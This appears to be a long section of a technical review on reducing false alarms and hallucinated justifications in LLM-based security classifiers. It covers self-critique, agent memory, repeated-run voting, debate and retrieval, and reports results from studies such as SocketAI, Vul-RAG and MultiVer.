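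For each file, GPT-3.5 Turbo (which the paper calls GPT-3) wrote five reports, each with a malware score from 0 to 1. It then wrote five critical reviews of those reports, with instructions to confirm that the reported issues were present in the code and to challenge vulnerability claims that rested on assumptions. In a final call, it chose the best review and improved it. GPT-4 went through the same stages with three reports and three reviews. The system flagged a package if any of its files had a final score above 0.5.

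| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious packages caught | 2,128 | 2,089 |
| Malicious packages missed | 52 | 90 |
| False alarms on 2,935 harmless packages | 195 | 3 |
| Precision in the test | 92% | 99.9% |
| Precision with 73 harmless packages per malicious one | 17% | 93% |

The last row uses the ratio that Ryan and colleagues estimated for the Python package index, so it is only a rough guide to npm. GPT-4 raised few false alarms, but it missed 38 more packages.

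Zahan and colleagues attribute 173 of GPT-3's 195 false alarms to hallucination. In the other 22, the model misclassified ordinary security weaknesses as malware. Most of the files behind the hallucinated alarms were empty or nearly empty. One readme file contained only the words "place holder", yet GPT-3's output described code that was probably gathering system information and sending it to an external server, and listed the way the code built the web address as a concern. GPT-4's response was that there was no code to analyse.

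A critic should have caught this error easily, since a file without code can't contain the reported behaviour, but the claim remained through both later stages. According to the researchers, GPT-3 tended to repeat its earlier errors, and the reports were often identical. Some reports with high malware scores merely repeated phrases from the blank template, such as "Purpose of this source code". Other reports didn't match their scores. GPT-4 said one package collected sensitive user information and sent it to a remote location, but scored it 0.4, which was too low to raise an alarm.

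These results don't show whether the critique step helped, because the researchers didn't run SocketAI without it or report how many alarms each stage added or withdrew. The reviews may have removed hundreds of invented alarms and left 195, or removed none. A simple program that skipped files without code would probably have prevented many of the 173 hallucinated alarms.

A more controlled experiment suggests why reviews repeat errors. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on difficult problems, with and without a wrong draft solution in the prompt. The models were told to verify any draft before solving the problem. On 21 problems from a mathematics competition, one wrong draft cut gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 58.6% to 20.5%. Stronger models were much less affected. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 84.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99.4%.

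Accuracy still fell substantially on most tasks when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. In Game of 24, where the researchers could compare the structure of solutions, the new attempts resembled the wrong draft more than solutions written from scratch did. When gpt-oss-20b repeatedly revised its own answers, its performance gradually got worse, while a majority vote over separate attempts got better. These results strengthen the case for withholding the first explanation from the critic, at least when the critic is a weaker model.

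### False lessons in an agent's memory

An error stored in memory can affect later items. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examines the notes that Reflexion agents keep between attempts, using old logs of GPT-3.5 Turbo doing household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. After a failure, the agent received only a signal that it had failed and had to infer the reason.

The researchers calculated a repetition rate, the share of notes after the first that are at least 85% similar to an earlier one. In 16 of the 50 tasks that produced notes, the rate was at least one half. None of the 121 notes for those 16 tasks named the right object. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 notes were about a tomato and a microwave. The correct instructions appeared again at the start of every attempt.

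Dixit and colleagues then reran the 16 tasks, wiping the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two of them on the first attempt, although they had taken seven and eight attempts with the notes. It failed the other 14 within the ten-attempt limit, and the researchers conclude that these were beyond its abilities. However, their figures for the original runs suggest that the agent had solved ten of those 14 within ten attempts, even with the wrong notes. The rerun may therefore have differed in some other way, such as a changed version of the model. The analysis may also have matched some notes to the wrong tasks, which would help explain how the agent succeeded with notes about other objects. The two quick successes are weak evidence that the notes did harm.

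The proposed repair, sensible in any case, is to have a program extract the failed actions from the agent's log and put them in the prompt for the next note, so the model doesn't have to guess what went wrong. With this change, 86% of the notes named the right object and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10, but the agent still solved only three of the 16 tasks. Without the change, GPT-4o mini named the right object in every note and solved two, so accurate notes weren't enough to solve most of the tasks.

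Notes seem to help newer models. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested three open models on three sets of tasks. Reflexion beat an agent without memory in all nine combinations, and on the household tasks it raised Gemma 4's success rate from 72.7% to 98.0%. ExpeL, a system that turns past attempts into general rules, did worse than the agent without memory in three of the nine. With Llama 4 Scout, it reduced success on the household tasks from 29.3% to 7.2%.

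An agent may relearn a bad rule after it is deleted, because memory still holds records of the actions the rule shaped, and the agent can infer the rule from them. Wang and colleagues therefore store only attempts and outcomes. Their agent writes new guidance for each task when needed and discards it afterwards. This method beat Reflexion in eight of the nine combinations.

False lessons are especially risky in alert triage because they can prevent their own correction. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a certain request always fails. The agent stops making the request, so it never discovers the mistake. A triage note saying "warnings about this logging library are false alarms" could have the same effect. The classifier would dismiss those warnings, nobody would review them, and nothing would contradict the note.

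A model can't safely judge its own lessons either. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) cites work in which agents without true labels overrated failed attempts and then reused them. Storing developers' decisions and the code they concerned is safer than storing the model's theory about them. The random checks of withdrawn alarms recommended in the previous section can also reveal that a stored note is false.

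### Why processing can't supply a missing fact

Some errors persist because the deciding fact is missing. Suppose the lookup table is in a helper class that the model can't see, and two projects contain identical copies of the flagged file. In one project, the helper returns the harmless string. In the other, it has a bug and returns the attacker's text. The correct verdicts are "no alarm" and "alarm", but the model can't tell the projects apart:

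1. The model receives the same prompt for both projects and uses the same parameters, so the probabilities for the first token of its reasoning are the same.
2. Whichever token it writes becomes part of the prompt for the next one, so any given line of reasoning is equally likely for both projects, however long it is.
3. A critique by the same model reads only that prompt and that reasoning, so its possible outputs are equally likely for both projects too.
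4. The probability of an alarm is therefore the same for both projects.

Recall must equal the false positive rate over many such pairs, apart from chance variation. Both rise with a more suspicious prompt and fall with a more cautious one.

Zhao and colleagues prove a general version. Let c be the question, A the correct answer, M the trained model, T all the text that the model produces over any number of calls, and R the final answer. Training may give the model information about A, the text comes only from the model, and the final answer comes only from the question and the text. This makes a chain:

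A → M → T → R

The mutual information I(A; R | c) measures how much R reduces the uncertainty about A for someone who already knows the question. By a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, no step in the chain can add information about A:

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; M | c)

The last term is what the model learned about this fact in training. If the m possible answers are equally likely, this also limits accuracy:

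P(R = A | c) ≤ (I(A; M | c) + log 2) / log m

With 1,000 possible answers, a model that knows nothing about the fact can answer at most about 10% of questions correctly. This limit is generous, since pure guessing would be right only 0.1% of the time. If the model answers 30% of such questions, at least 20% of all its responses must be wrong, and if it answers 80%, at least 70% must be wrong. More thinking can therefore produce more wrong answers without improving accuracy if it leads the model to answer more often.

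With only two labels, the formula's limit is 100%, so it doesn't restrict verdicts, though the argument about the two projects does. The formula is more relevant to the details in a justification, such as the name of a function that supposedly makes the input safe, because these have many possible values.

### When reasoning can still find the answer

The argument applies only to facts missing from both the prompt and the model. It does not apply to the original lookup-table program, because that program's single file is enough to answer the question.

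Zhao and colleagues compared reasoning with and without a search tool on 200 difficult research questions. When GPT-5 mini had the tool, a higher reasoning setting raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens at the higher setting, but its accuracy didn't change and its wrong answers rose by more than ten percentage points.

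A model may also need some reasoning to retrieve a fact it has stored. Turning thinking on, rather than extending it, raised GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA from 20.1% to 41.4% and reduced its wrong answers from 24.5% to 14.9%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy rose by about 10 points, but wrong answers rose by 19.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons for such gains. One is the extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, the model still answered 26.2% of questions correctly, compared with 20.6% without thinking. The other is that recalling related facts can lead the model to the answer, though those facts may be false. The final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every fact in the reasoning was correct, and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Harder questions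 probably explain part of this difference, but some of it remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

Models invent many details despite knowing the relevant facts. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) attributes nearly 70% of the hallucinations it analysed in reasoning models to facts the model knew but got wrong while reasoning. A fresh attempt could correct such an error. But when the model lacks the fact, its own critique can't identify what is missing, as *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

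The evidence does not show that better reasoning makes models less truthful in general. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this trade-off in 58 sources and found no comparison under matched conditions establishing that a change had improved reasoning while making a model less factually reliable.

For each false alarm, a builder can check whether the prompt contained the fact needed to classify the input correctly. If it did, a better prompt or model may fix the error. If it didn't, the system needs to fetch the fact or let the classifier decline to answer.

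### Warning signs to log

A system can record many signs of an unsupported justification automatically, while others need a model judge or a person:

- The classifier declines after brief reasoning but raises an alarm after longer reasoning, without having read anything new.
- The reasoning mentions a check that doesn't appear in the system's log, such as reading documentation or opening another file.
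- The justification names a function, file or web address that appears nowhere in the material the model read.
- A claim changes from "may" to "does", but the model cites no further evidence for it.
- The report describes what the code does, but the input is empty, cut off or contains no code.
- The report repeats phrases from its template, or its score contradicts its text.
- A critique or stored note is nearly identical to an earlier one. The 85% similarity threshold is a reasonable starting point.
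- The final report describes a different flaw from the one in the original warning. This happened to an agent that the section on evidence about the case itself discusses.
- A stored lesson has no developer's decision or test result behind it.

Length is a weaker sign of fabrication. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) found that longer reasoning about molecules generally contained more fabrication. But training one model to ground its claims reduced fabrication to 4.3% of claims without shortening its reasoning, while the most faithful of the other models fabricated about one claim in seven. The variation between a model's repeated answers was also a poor guide to how much it fabricated. The share of unsupported claims is more useful to log than either length or variation.

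Nobody has shown how well these signs distinguish true security alarms from false ones, so a builder should count how often each sign appears on true and false alarms in the test set. If a sign appears on 40% of false alarms and 5% of true ones, its presence is a good reason to rerun the item from scratch or send it to a person. If it is equally common on both, it can't help tell them apart, though it may still identify a report that needs correcting before a developer acts on it.

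## Comparing several verdicts instead of trusting one critic

A critic that reads the first verdict can repeat its mistakes. One way to avoid this is to judge the item in several separate runs and compare the verdicts. The simplest form is self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over separate chains of thought. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), self-consistency raised accuracy on school mathematics by 17.9 points in the original experiments, but the gain shrinks as the underlying model improves.

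### Three runs with independent errors

Suppose the classifier from the 10,000-item example, with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, judges every item three times. Let q be the probability that a single run raises an alarm. If the runs err independently, at least two of the three raise an alarm with probability

3q² (1 − q) + q³

The result is 0.7% for a harmless item, where q is 0.05, and 97.2% for a harmful one, where q is 0.9. A majority vote would cut false alarms from 495 to 72 and catch 97 harmful items instead of 90, raising precision from 15% to 58%. Unanimous alarms would be almost conclusive, since all three runs would flag about 73 harmful items and only one harmless item.

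### Three runs with shared errors

Runs of one model use the same parameters and read the same code. If the model is wrong about a library function, most of its runs will probably make the same mistake. Suppose three runs vote, and on a random 80% of items the second and third repeat the first run's verdict, while on the rest all three are independent. The correlation between any two runs' verdicts is then 0.8.

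| Alarm if | Recall | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| a single run alarms | 90% | 495 | 15% |
| *independent errors:* any of three alarms | 99.9% | 1,412 | 7% |
| at least two alarm | 97% | 72 | 58% |
| all three alarm | 73% | 1 | 98% |
| *shared errors:* any of three alarms | 92% | 678 | 12% |
| at least two alarm | 91% | 410 | 18% |
| all three alarm | 87% | 396 | 18% |

When the verdicts share errors, three matching alarms are right 18% of the time, compared with 15% for one alarm, so their agreement adds very little evidence.

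A correlation of 0.8 is realistic. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) ran up to 30 copies of each of 13 small open models on questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. The correlation between copies ranged from 0.53 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.78. The copies didn't communicate, but they were correlated because each model was nearly always right on some questions and nearly always wrong on others.

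With correlation ρ, N runs carry as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At 0.8, three runs are worth 1.15 and no number of runs is worth more than 1.25. In the experiment, 30 copies were worth between 1.07 and 1.53.

Fortuna and Bertalanič also derive a limit on how much voting can change accuracy, however many runs vote. If a single run is right with average probability p, the change is at most 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). In the example, the false positive rate could fall by at most 1.9 points and recall could rise by at most 3.6 points. Even if voting reached both limits, precision would be only about 23%.

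Most of their models had to answer before explaining. The two that reasoned first had a lower average correlation (0.66, against 0.81 for the others). They gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from using 30 voters instead of one, while the others changed by a point or less. So voting helps more when the classifier reasons before answering. Raising the temperature made one model's answers more varied but didn't change the accuracy of the vote.

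### Any alarm or most alarms

The number of runs that must flag an item works like a threshold. Flagging an item when any run flags it increases both recall and false positives. Requiring most runs to agree reduces false positives. In the example it also raises recall slightly, but only because each run already catches most harmful items. If a single run catches a subtle flaw 40% of the time, a majority of three independent runs catches it 35% of the time, while the "any" rule catches it 78% of the time.

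Majority voting works poorly when individual judges miss most errors. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), a majority of 14 model judges caught only 19.2% of invalid outputs. Letting a small minority veto an output raised this to 30.9%, and the judges still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. Favouring recall can also produce many false positives. *MultiVer* (2026), a multi-agent detector that favours recall, wrongly flagged 86 of 102 repaired code samples.

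Some systems mix the two rules. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026), one model reads the plain code and two others read diagrams of its structure. The system raises an alarm if the first model does, or if both of the others do. This protects recall but keeps every false alarm from the first model.

A vote among models can reduce false alarms mainly by raising fewer alarms overall, with little gain in accuracy. *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (Zibaeirad, 2025) tested ten older models on flawed Linux kernel code and the repaired versions, and counted code as flawed when at least 70% of the models said it was. The vote correctly cleared 136 repaired versions, compared with an average of 102 for a single model, but it caught only 179 flawed ones, compared with 204. In total, the vote was right 315 times, compared with an average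 of 306 for a single model and 320 for one of the ten, Gemma2-27b.

### Different models as voters or critics

Using different models should make errors more independent, but the errors are still correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

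That measure doesn't work for a classifier with two labels, because two wrong verdicts always match. Such a classifier needs a measure of whether the models fail on the same items. Another of their tests, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted jobs, comes closer to measuring this. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their differences from human ratings was about 0.65. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies.

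In the same study, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company. A critic from another company is therefore a sensible choice, but it will still approve some mistakes made by the model it checks.

Weak models can also outvote a strong one. Fortuna and Bertalanič's best pool of five models scored 83.2%, while its strongest member scored 86.8% alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote of all 15 scored only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%.

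In *Towards Effective Complementary Security Analysis using Large Language Models*, Wagner, Müller and colleagues (2025) measured the separate effects of repeated runs and different models on alert triage. They used 403 scanner warnings from the OWASP Benchmark, 275 real and 128 false. Each model scored every warning from 0 to 10, and the researchers set each model's threshold as high as they could without dismissing a real flaw.

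| False alarms dismissed, out of 128 | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 73 | 80 |
| Phi-4 | 75 | 76 |
| Any of the three models | – | 102 |

Running a model five times per warning instead of once dismissed between one and seven more false alarms. Pooling the three models' dismissals helped more but took 15 runs per warning. If the models' failures had been independent, the pool would have left about seven false alarms. It left 26, so all three models failed on many of the same warnings.

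Wagner and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test labels, so the absence of missed flaws is less reassuring. Even without that problem, finding no misses among 275 real flaws is compatible with a miss rate of up to 1.4%. Combining the models' dismissals also includes their mistaken ones. On 114 warnings from a real project, GPT-4o dismissed one real flaw. The other two models together dismissed 25 of the 65 false alarms and no real flaws, but their thresholds also depended on the labels.

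### Sending disagreements to a person

A majority vote treats a two-to-one split the same as unanimity. A system can instead accept unanimous verdicts and send split ones to a person. *Large Language Model based Smart Contract Auditing with LLMBugScanner* (2025) supports this approach, since four or five models usually agreed when the combined verdict was right, and low agreement often accompanied errors.

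In the example with shared errors, the three runs would disagree on about 288 of the 10,000 items, five of them harmful. A careful reviewer would settle all of these correctly. But the unanimous verdicts would still include 396 false alarms and eight missed harmful items, so the reviewer also needs to check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

### A judge that compares the reasoning

A judge can read the reasons behind each verdict instead of counting votes. Suppose two runs report command injection in the lookup-table program and a third explains that the command uses a different key. A majority vote would produce a false positive, but a judge could check the claim about the keys and accept the third verdict. If all three runs miss the difference in keys, the judge has no disagreement to investigate.

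In *Using LLMs to Adjudicate Static-Analysis Alerts with Error Reduction Techniques*, Klieber, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of comparing verdicts on scanner warnings. Both run the model several times. The simpler one, a *consistency check*, checks whether the verdicts match. The other, *reasoning evaluation*, asks the model to assess the reasoning from each run and choose a verdict.

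The evaluation used three test suites: Juliet, a large public collection of small programs with planted flaws; FormAI, a set of programs written by a language model; and SV-COMP, from a competition for software verification tools. The main models were o4-mini, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. With the added methods, all three reached at least 98% recall and at least 94.8% specificity on every suite. Specificity is the share of false alarms that the system correctly dismisses, so the false positive rate was at most 5.2%. The Juliet and SV-COMP results used only the consistency check, while the FormAI results used both methods.

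Those minimum figures would give a precision of about 86% at Tencent's base rate of 24%, but only 16% at a base rate of 1%. Recall here includes real bugs that the system marks for manual attention, so a system can raise its recall by sending more warnings to people, but this lowers its specificity.

These figures reflect the models and the methods together. The models are already strong at this task, so a high final score doesn't show how many errors the consistency check or the reasoning evaluation removed. The FormAI figures also don't separate the effects of the two methods. Wagner and colleagues measured small gains from repeated runs, which is a reason not to credit repetition with most of the performance here, though their models were older and they combined the runs differently.

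Memorisation may also have helped. Klieber and colleagues removed identifying details from Juliet programs and found that o4-mini could often still identify the test case. They therefore base their claims about new code mainly on FormAI. A model may have been trained on the FormAI programs, but not on the correct answers, because they judged the warnings by hand and kept the answers unpublished.

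### Debate between agents

In a debate, several copies of a model, or several different models, answer separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own. A vote or a judge then decides the final verdict. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates among five agents with a majority vote over the agents' first answers. Across seven tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% alone, 73.8% with the best form of debate and 76.9% with the vote. The vote also needed fewer model calls because it skipped the debate rounds.

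For this model, the vote's advantage came entirely from a test of simple arithmetic, where it scored 99% and the best debate scored 76%. On the other six tests, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%, a 0.2-point gain that still hardly justifies the extra calls.

Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model in which each agent moves towards the answers it reads, in proportion to how many agents gave them. Individual agents may change their answers, but on average their belief in the right answer stays the same. However, the model includes only the answers and not the arguments for them. It therefore leaves out the case that makes debate attractive, in which one agent points to a decisive line of code and the others correct their answers because of it.

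Fortuna and Bertalanič found large gains from revision, but the number of peers hardly mattered. On school mathematics, accuracy rose by 26.5 points when an agent had one peer and by 26.6 points when it had 29. Most of the models had initially answered before reasoning, so much of the gain probably came from being able to reason before giving a revised answer.

Two phishing studies from 2025 report good results for debate, but neither includes a majority vote or compares methods on equal budgets, as the section on setting up a test recommends. Li, Manickam and colleagues (2025), in *PhishDebate*, gave four agents different parts of the evidence: a website's address, its underlying HTML code, its visible text and signs that it imitated a brand. A moderator decided whether the agents needed another round, and a judge gave the verdict. With GPT-4o mini on 500 phishing and 500 legitimate sites,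 the results were:

| | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 97.4% | 93.4% | 98.0% |
| False positive rate | 63.4% | 12.0% | 10.2% |
| Precision | 60.6% | 88.6% | 90.6% |
| Seconds per site | 4.7 | 10.5 | 37.5 |

Most of the improvement in precision came with chain of thought. Debate took more than three times as long as chain of thought and added two points of precision and nearly five of recall. That comparison counts 50 sites that the chain-of-thought classifier labelled "uncertain" as errors, including 34 as false positives. Without them, chain of thought produced 26 false positives and missed 17 phishing sites, while debate produced 51 and missed 10. A builder who could send 50 sites in every thousand to a person for review might prefer chain of thought. If 1% of sites were phishing, debate's precision would be only about 9%.

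Agreement after a debate is weaker evidence than agreement before it, as one case from the study shows. A phishing site displayed a harmless-looking error page at an address that suggested the bank Wells Fargo. Two agents first judged the site legitimate, one of them with 99% confidence, because its code and text contained nothing suspicious. Both switched after reading the other agents' concerns about the address. The second-round verdict was unanimous and correct, but it still rested on the address alone.

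Nguyen, Childress and Yin (2025), in *Debate-Driven Multi-Agent LLMs for Phishing Email Detection*, had one agent argue that an email was phishing and another that it was legitimate. A judge decided after two rounds, so each email took five model calls. On five public email collections, debates between GPT-4 and Llama 2 with GPT-4 as judge were right 98.7% to 99.4% of the time, less than a percentage point better than debates using only GPT-4. The study compared only debates, so it can't show whether debating helped. One collection contained no legitimate emails, so its accuracy score doesn't measure false positives.

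### Triggering the flaw

Running the code provides evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion. Klieber and colleagues also asked a model to write a program that would trigger the suspected flaw. The model can accidentally write an invalid program, for example one that passes a value the real software would never pass, so they added a validity check. The check rejected every attempt to trigger a false alarm, so a program that passes it is strong evidence of a real flaw.

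*VulnSAGE* (2026) applies the same kind of proof to large open-source projects. In one case, its model identified a mismatch between how much memory the image library libtiff reserves and how much data it copies. The system then generated an image file that triggered the error while a memory-checking tool was running. It reproduced 104 defects this way.

A failed attempt to trigger a flaw proves much less than a successful one, because dismissing the warning means claiming that no input could trigger the flaw. For the lookup-table program, a thousand harmless requests would be weaker evidence than the two lines showing that the command uses the fixed string. A builder can therefore put warnings about triggered flaws first, but shouldn't withdraw the others just because the model failed to trigger those flaws.

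*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a similarly cautious way to dismiss warnings. Its system, EVIDENT, uses a language model to reconstruct the surroundings of a piece of Android driver code, then lets a conventional program analyser decide whether a warning about that code stands. Methods that left the decision to a language model often dismissed more false alarms, but with every model tested they also dismissed confirmed bugs. Letting the model overrule the analyser at the end dismissed some real bugs and no additional false alarms.

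## Retrieving labelled examples and reference knowledge

Several runs of one model can make the same error because the model lacks relevant knowledge. Retrieval is meant to supply that knowledge from records of past cases, which show how people judged similar items or what usually causes a certain kind of flaw.

### From a store to a verdict

The builder first collects records in a store. For triage, a record might hold an old warning, the code around it, the developer's decision and the reason for it. The store in *MultiVer* holds 1,199 labelled examples, drawn from two collections of known bugs and a set of synthetic ones.

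Many search programs find the records closest to a new item by turning each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Another method, BM25, counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. Either method can pick code that looks like the new code but fails for a different reason. *Vul-RAG* (2024), which describes a detector for flaws in the Linux kernel, gives an example in which a search by code alone found a function that used many of the same resources as the new one but had an unrelated flaw. When the search also used a description of what the code does, it found a function with the same flaw, a failure to handle events that arrive while a device is being removed.

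The prompt should mark which text is the new item and which is a record, and require the model to give, with its verdict, the records it relied on and the matching lines of the new code. Suppose a model clears a program because "the value never leaves the table, as in record 3". Record 3 supports that claim only for the old program, so the justification also needs support from a line in the new one.

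### How examples help and mislead

*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two Python packages that make a useful pair of examples. The harmless one fetches an image from a server on the same machine and converts it to base64, a way of writing data as plain text. The malicious one reads the system's password file, converts it the same way and sends it to an outside address. Three leading scanners flagged both. Shown the two packages together, a model can learn to judge by the kind of data and its destination rather than by the conversion and network request, which appear in both.

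If the prompt contains only the malicious package, the model might flag anything that converts data and contacts a server. In this error, called *label copying*, the model gives the new item its neighbours' label without checking whether the reason for that label applies. Label copying causes false positives when the neighbours are harmful and misses when they are harmless. The model is especially likely to miss a new kind of attack, because the closest neighbours may be ordinary code that uses the same functions.

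A flawed function and its repaired version are nearly the same text, so a similarity search returns nearly the same neighbours for both. The labels on those neighbours then bias the classifier toward the same verdict for both versions, even though only one is flawed.

Examples can also help for reasons unrelated to similarity. In *Large Language Model for Vulnerability Detection* (2024), GPT-3.5 called every function harmless when it had no examples, which made it right half the time. Randomly chosen examples raised its accuracy to as much as 61%, and similar ones to as much as 60%. The examples may mainly have shown the model that it could answer "vulnerable". A test of retrieval therefore needs random examples as a control, to show whether choosing similar ones helps. Ryan and colleagues also tried a prompt with worked examples, and found no meaningful association between the type of prompt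 and how well models identified suspicious behaviours.

### Fewer alarms without better judgment

*MultiVer* is a useful case because the paper reports results with and without retrieval. For each item, the search adds five similar examples and three descriptions of causes and fixes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reads them before judging the code. The system raises an alarm if either its security agent or its correctness agent objects. The test contained 100 vulnerable Python samples and 102 repaired ones:

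| | With retrieval | Without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 82.7% | 92.0% |
| False positive rate | 85.0% | 94.1% |
| Precision | 48.8% | 48.9% |
| F1 score | 61.4% | 63.9% |

Precision was 48.8% with retrieval (82.7 / (82.7 + 86.7), where 86.7 is 85.0% of the 102 repaired samples) and 48.9% without it (92 / (92 + 96)). Retrieval removed 10.1% of the true alarms and 9.7% of the false ones, about the same as withdrawing one alarm in ten at random. It lowered the false positive rate by nine points but also lowered F1, so either metric alone would be misleading. The system couldn't tell flawed code from repaired code with or without retrieval. Flagging every sample would have given a precision of 49.5% and an F1 score of 66.2%, better than both versions.

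*MultiVer* attributes the drop in alarms to the retrieved examples, which resemble the new code in syntax and tie the model to known patterns, so that it misses unfamiliar flaws and also stops flagging some safe code. This is plausible, but no experiment in the paper tests it. The alarm rule may also hide some of retrieval's effect. If the examples lead one agent to correctly judge a repaired function safe, the system still flags the function whenever the other agent flags it.

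The paper suggests retrieving descriptions of causes and fixes instead of similar code. The system already retrieves three such descriptions for each item, so supplying them evidently isn't enough, and the model also has to use them well.

### Retrieving causes and fixes

*Vul-RAG* gives the model a procedure for using retrieved examples. To build the store, GPT-3.5 takes a known flaw, its official description and its fix, and generates an explanation of why the fix was necessary. It then condenses the explanation into a cause and a remedy, replacing function and variable names with general descriptions. *Vul-RAG* uses a separate summary of what the code does only for searching.

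For each new function, the system searches separately with the code, a one-sentence statement of its purpose and a list of its behaviours. Each search returns ten records. A record's score is the sum of 1/rank over the searches that returned it, so a record that ranks high in all three can outscore one that comes first in a single search. For example, a record ranked second in all three scores 1.5, while one ranked first in one search, fourth in another and missing from the third scores 1.25.

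GPT-4 then takes the ten best records one at a time and checks whether the new code contains the recorded cause and the recorded remedy. If the cause is present and the remedy is missing, the system raises an alarm and stops. If no record leads to an alarm, it clears the function. This can distinguish a flawed function from its repaired version even when both retrieve the same record, because the record describes the remedy and only the repaired version contains that remedy.

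On 592 pairs of flawed and repaired kernel functions, the results were:

| | Recall | False positive rate | Pairs with both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 21% | about 20% | 5% |
| GPT-4 with similar code | 23% | 23% | 1% |
| *Vul-RAG* | 61% | 40% | 21% |

Given retrieved examples of similar code, GPT-4 could not distinguish the original functions from their repaired versions. When it was given causes and remedies, its recall exceeded its false positive rate by about 22 points, so this kind of retrieval improved discrimination. It also doubled the share of repaired functions that GPT-4 wrongly flagged.

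Some of those false alarms may come from checking records one at a time, since a single match is enough to flag a function. If each irrelevant record had an independent 5% chance of a false match, checking ten records would falsely flag about 40% of harmless functions. The comparison with GPT-4 alone is also uneven, because *Vul-RAG* makes many more model calls per function.

### Why the replications look worse than they are

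Kaniewski, Schmidt and Heer (2026), in *Revisiting Vul-RAG*, ran Vul-RAG with 15 open models on 586 pairs. The best model judged both versions correctly in 29% of pairs, four percentage points above random guessing. Using newer or larger models barely improved the results. A later version of the original system, using GPT-4o, had reached 32%.

These figures make the system look barely better than a coin, but they leave out the pairs that a classifier gets exactly backwards. The difference between recall and the false positive rate always equals

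(share of pairs with both verdicts right) − (share with both verdicts wrong)

Random guessing gets 25% of pairs right and 25% backwards, for a difference of zero. The published averages imply that QwQ-32B got 29% right and only about 9% backwards, a difference of 20 points. In most of the remaining pairs, it gave both versions the same verdict. DeepSeek-R1-8B also got 29% right, but about 15% backwards, so QwQ-32B is clearly the better classifier even though their headline scores are the same. Neither model was run without retrieval, so the replication can't show how much of their ability to tell the versions apart came from the retrieved knowledge.

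A second study, *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), compared three systems that retrieve labelled code with two that retrieve knowledge about flaws, all on the same test. Averaged over the five open models that worked with every system, the systems that retrieve code judged 3% to 8% of pairs correctly. Of the two that retrieve knowledge, *Vul-RAG* judged 20% correctly and the other 12%. The systems also differ in their prompts and number of steps, so the type of material retrieved may not explain the whole difference.

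Results from GRACE, one of the code-retrieving systems, show how hard it is to diagnose label copying from scores alone. With GRACE's prompts, Llama-3.1-8B labelled almost everything vulnerable, while Qwen3.6-27B hardly ever identified a vulnerable function. GRACE picks its example before the model receives the prompt, so the examples alone can't explain both results.

### Lessons drawn from past errors

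A store can also hold descriptions of the model's own typical mistakes. The fake-news detector RoE-FND (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) builds such a store from news items with known labels. One analyst, a model with access to evidence, judges each item. A second analyst is given the correct label and writes an analysis that reaches it. When the first analyst is wrong, another model call compares the two analyses and records the error.

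For each new item, the system generates one analysis freely and a second that supports the opposite verdict. It retrieves the lesson from the most similar past item and turns it into advice, which a judge uses to choose the better analysis.

On CHEF, a set of Chinese news claims, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 74% to 89%. The published scores imply that recall rose slightly, from 88% to 91%, while the false positive rate fell from about 40% to 13%. The model therefore separated the classes better, whichever one the researchers counted as positive. It also separated them better on PolitiFact, a set of political claims, where recall rose from 28% to 83%, but the false positive rate rose too, from about 12% to about 40%. A builder with little tolerance for false alarms might prefer the original.

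Retrieval accounts for only part of these gains. The researchers also removed one element at a time, with these effects on accuracy:

| | CHEF | Snopes | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 82.8% | 82.4% | 72.1% |
| Random past items instead of similar ones | 69.4% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| One analysis instead of two opposed ones | 72.5% | 73.6% | 64.5% |
| Stored analyses without the lessons | 61.0% | 63.3% | 54.9% |

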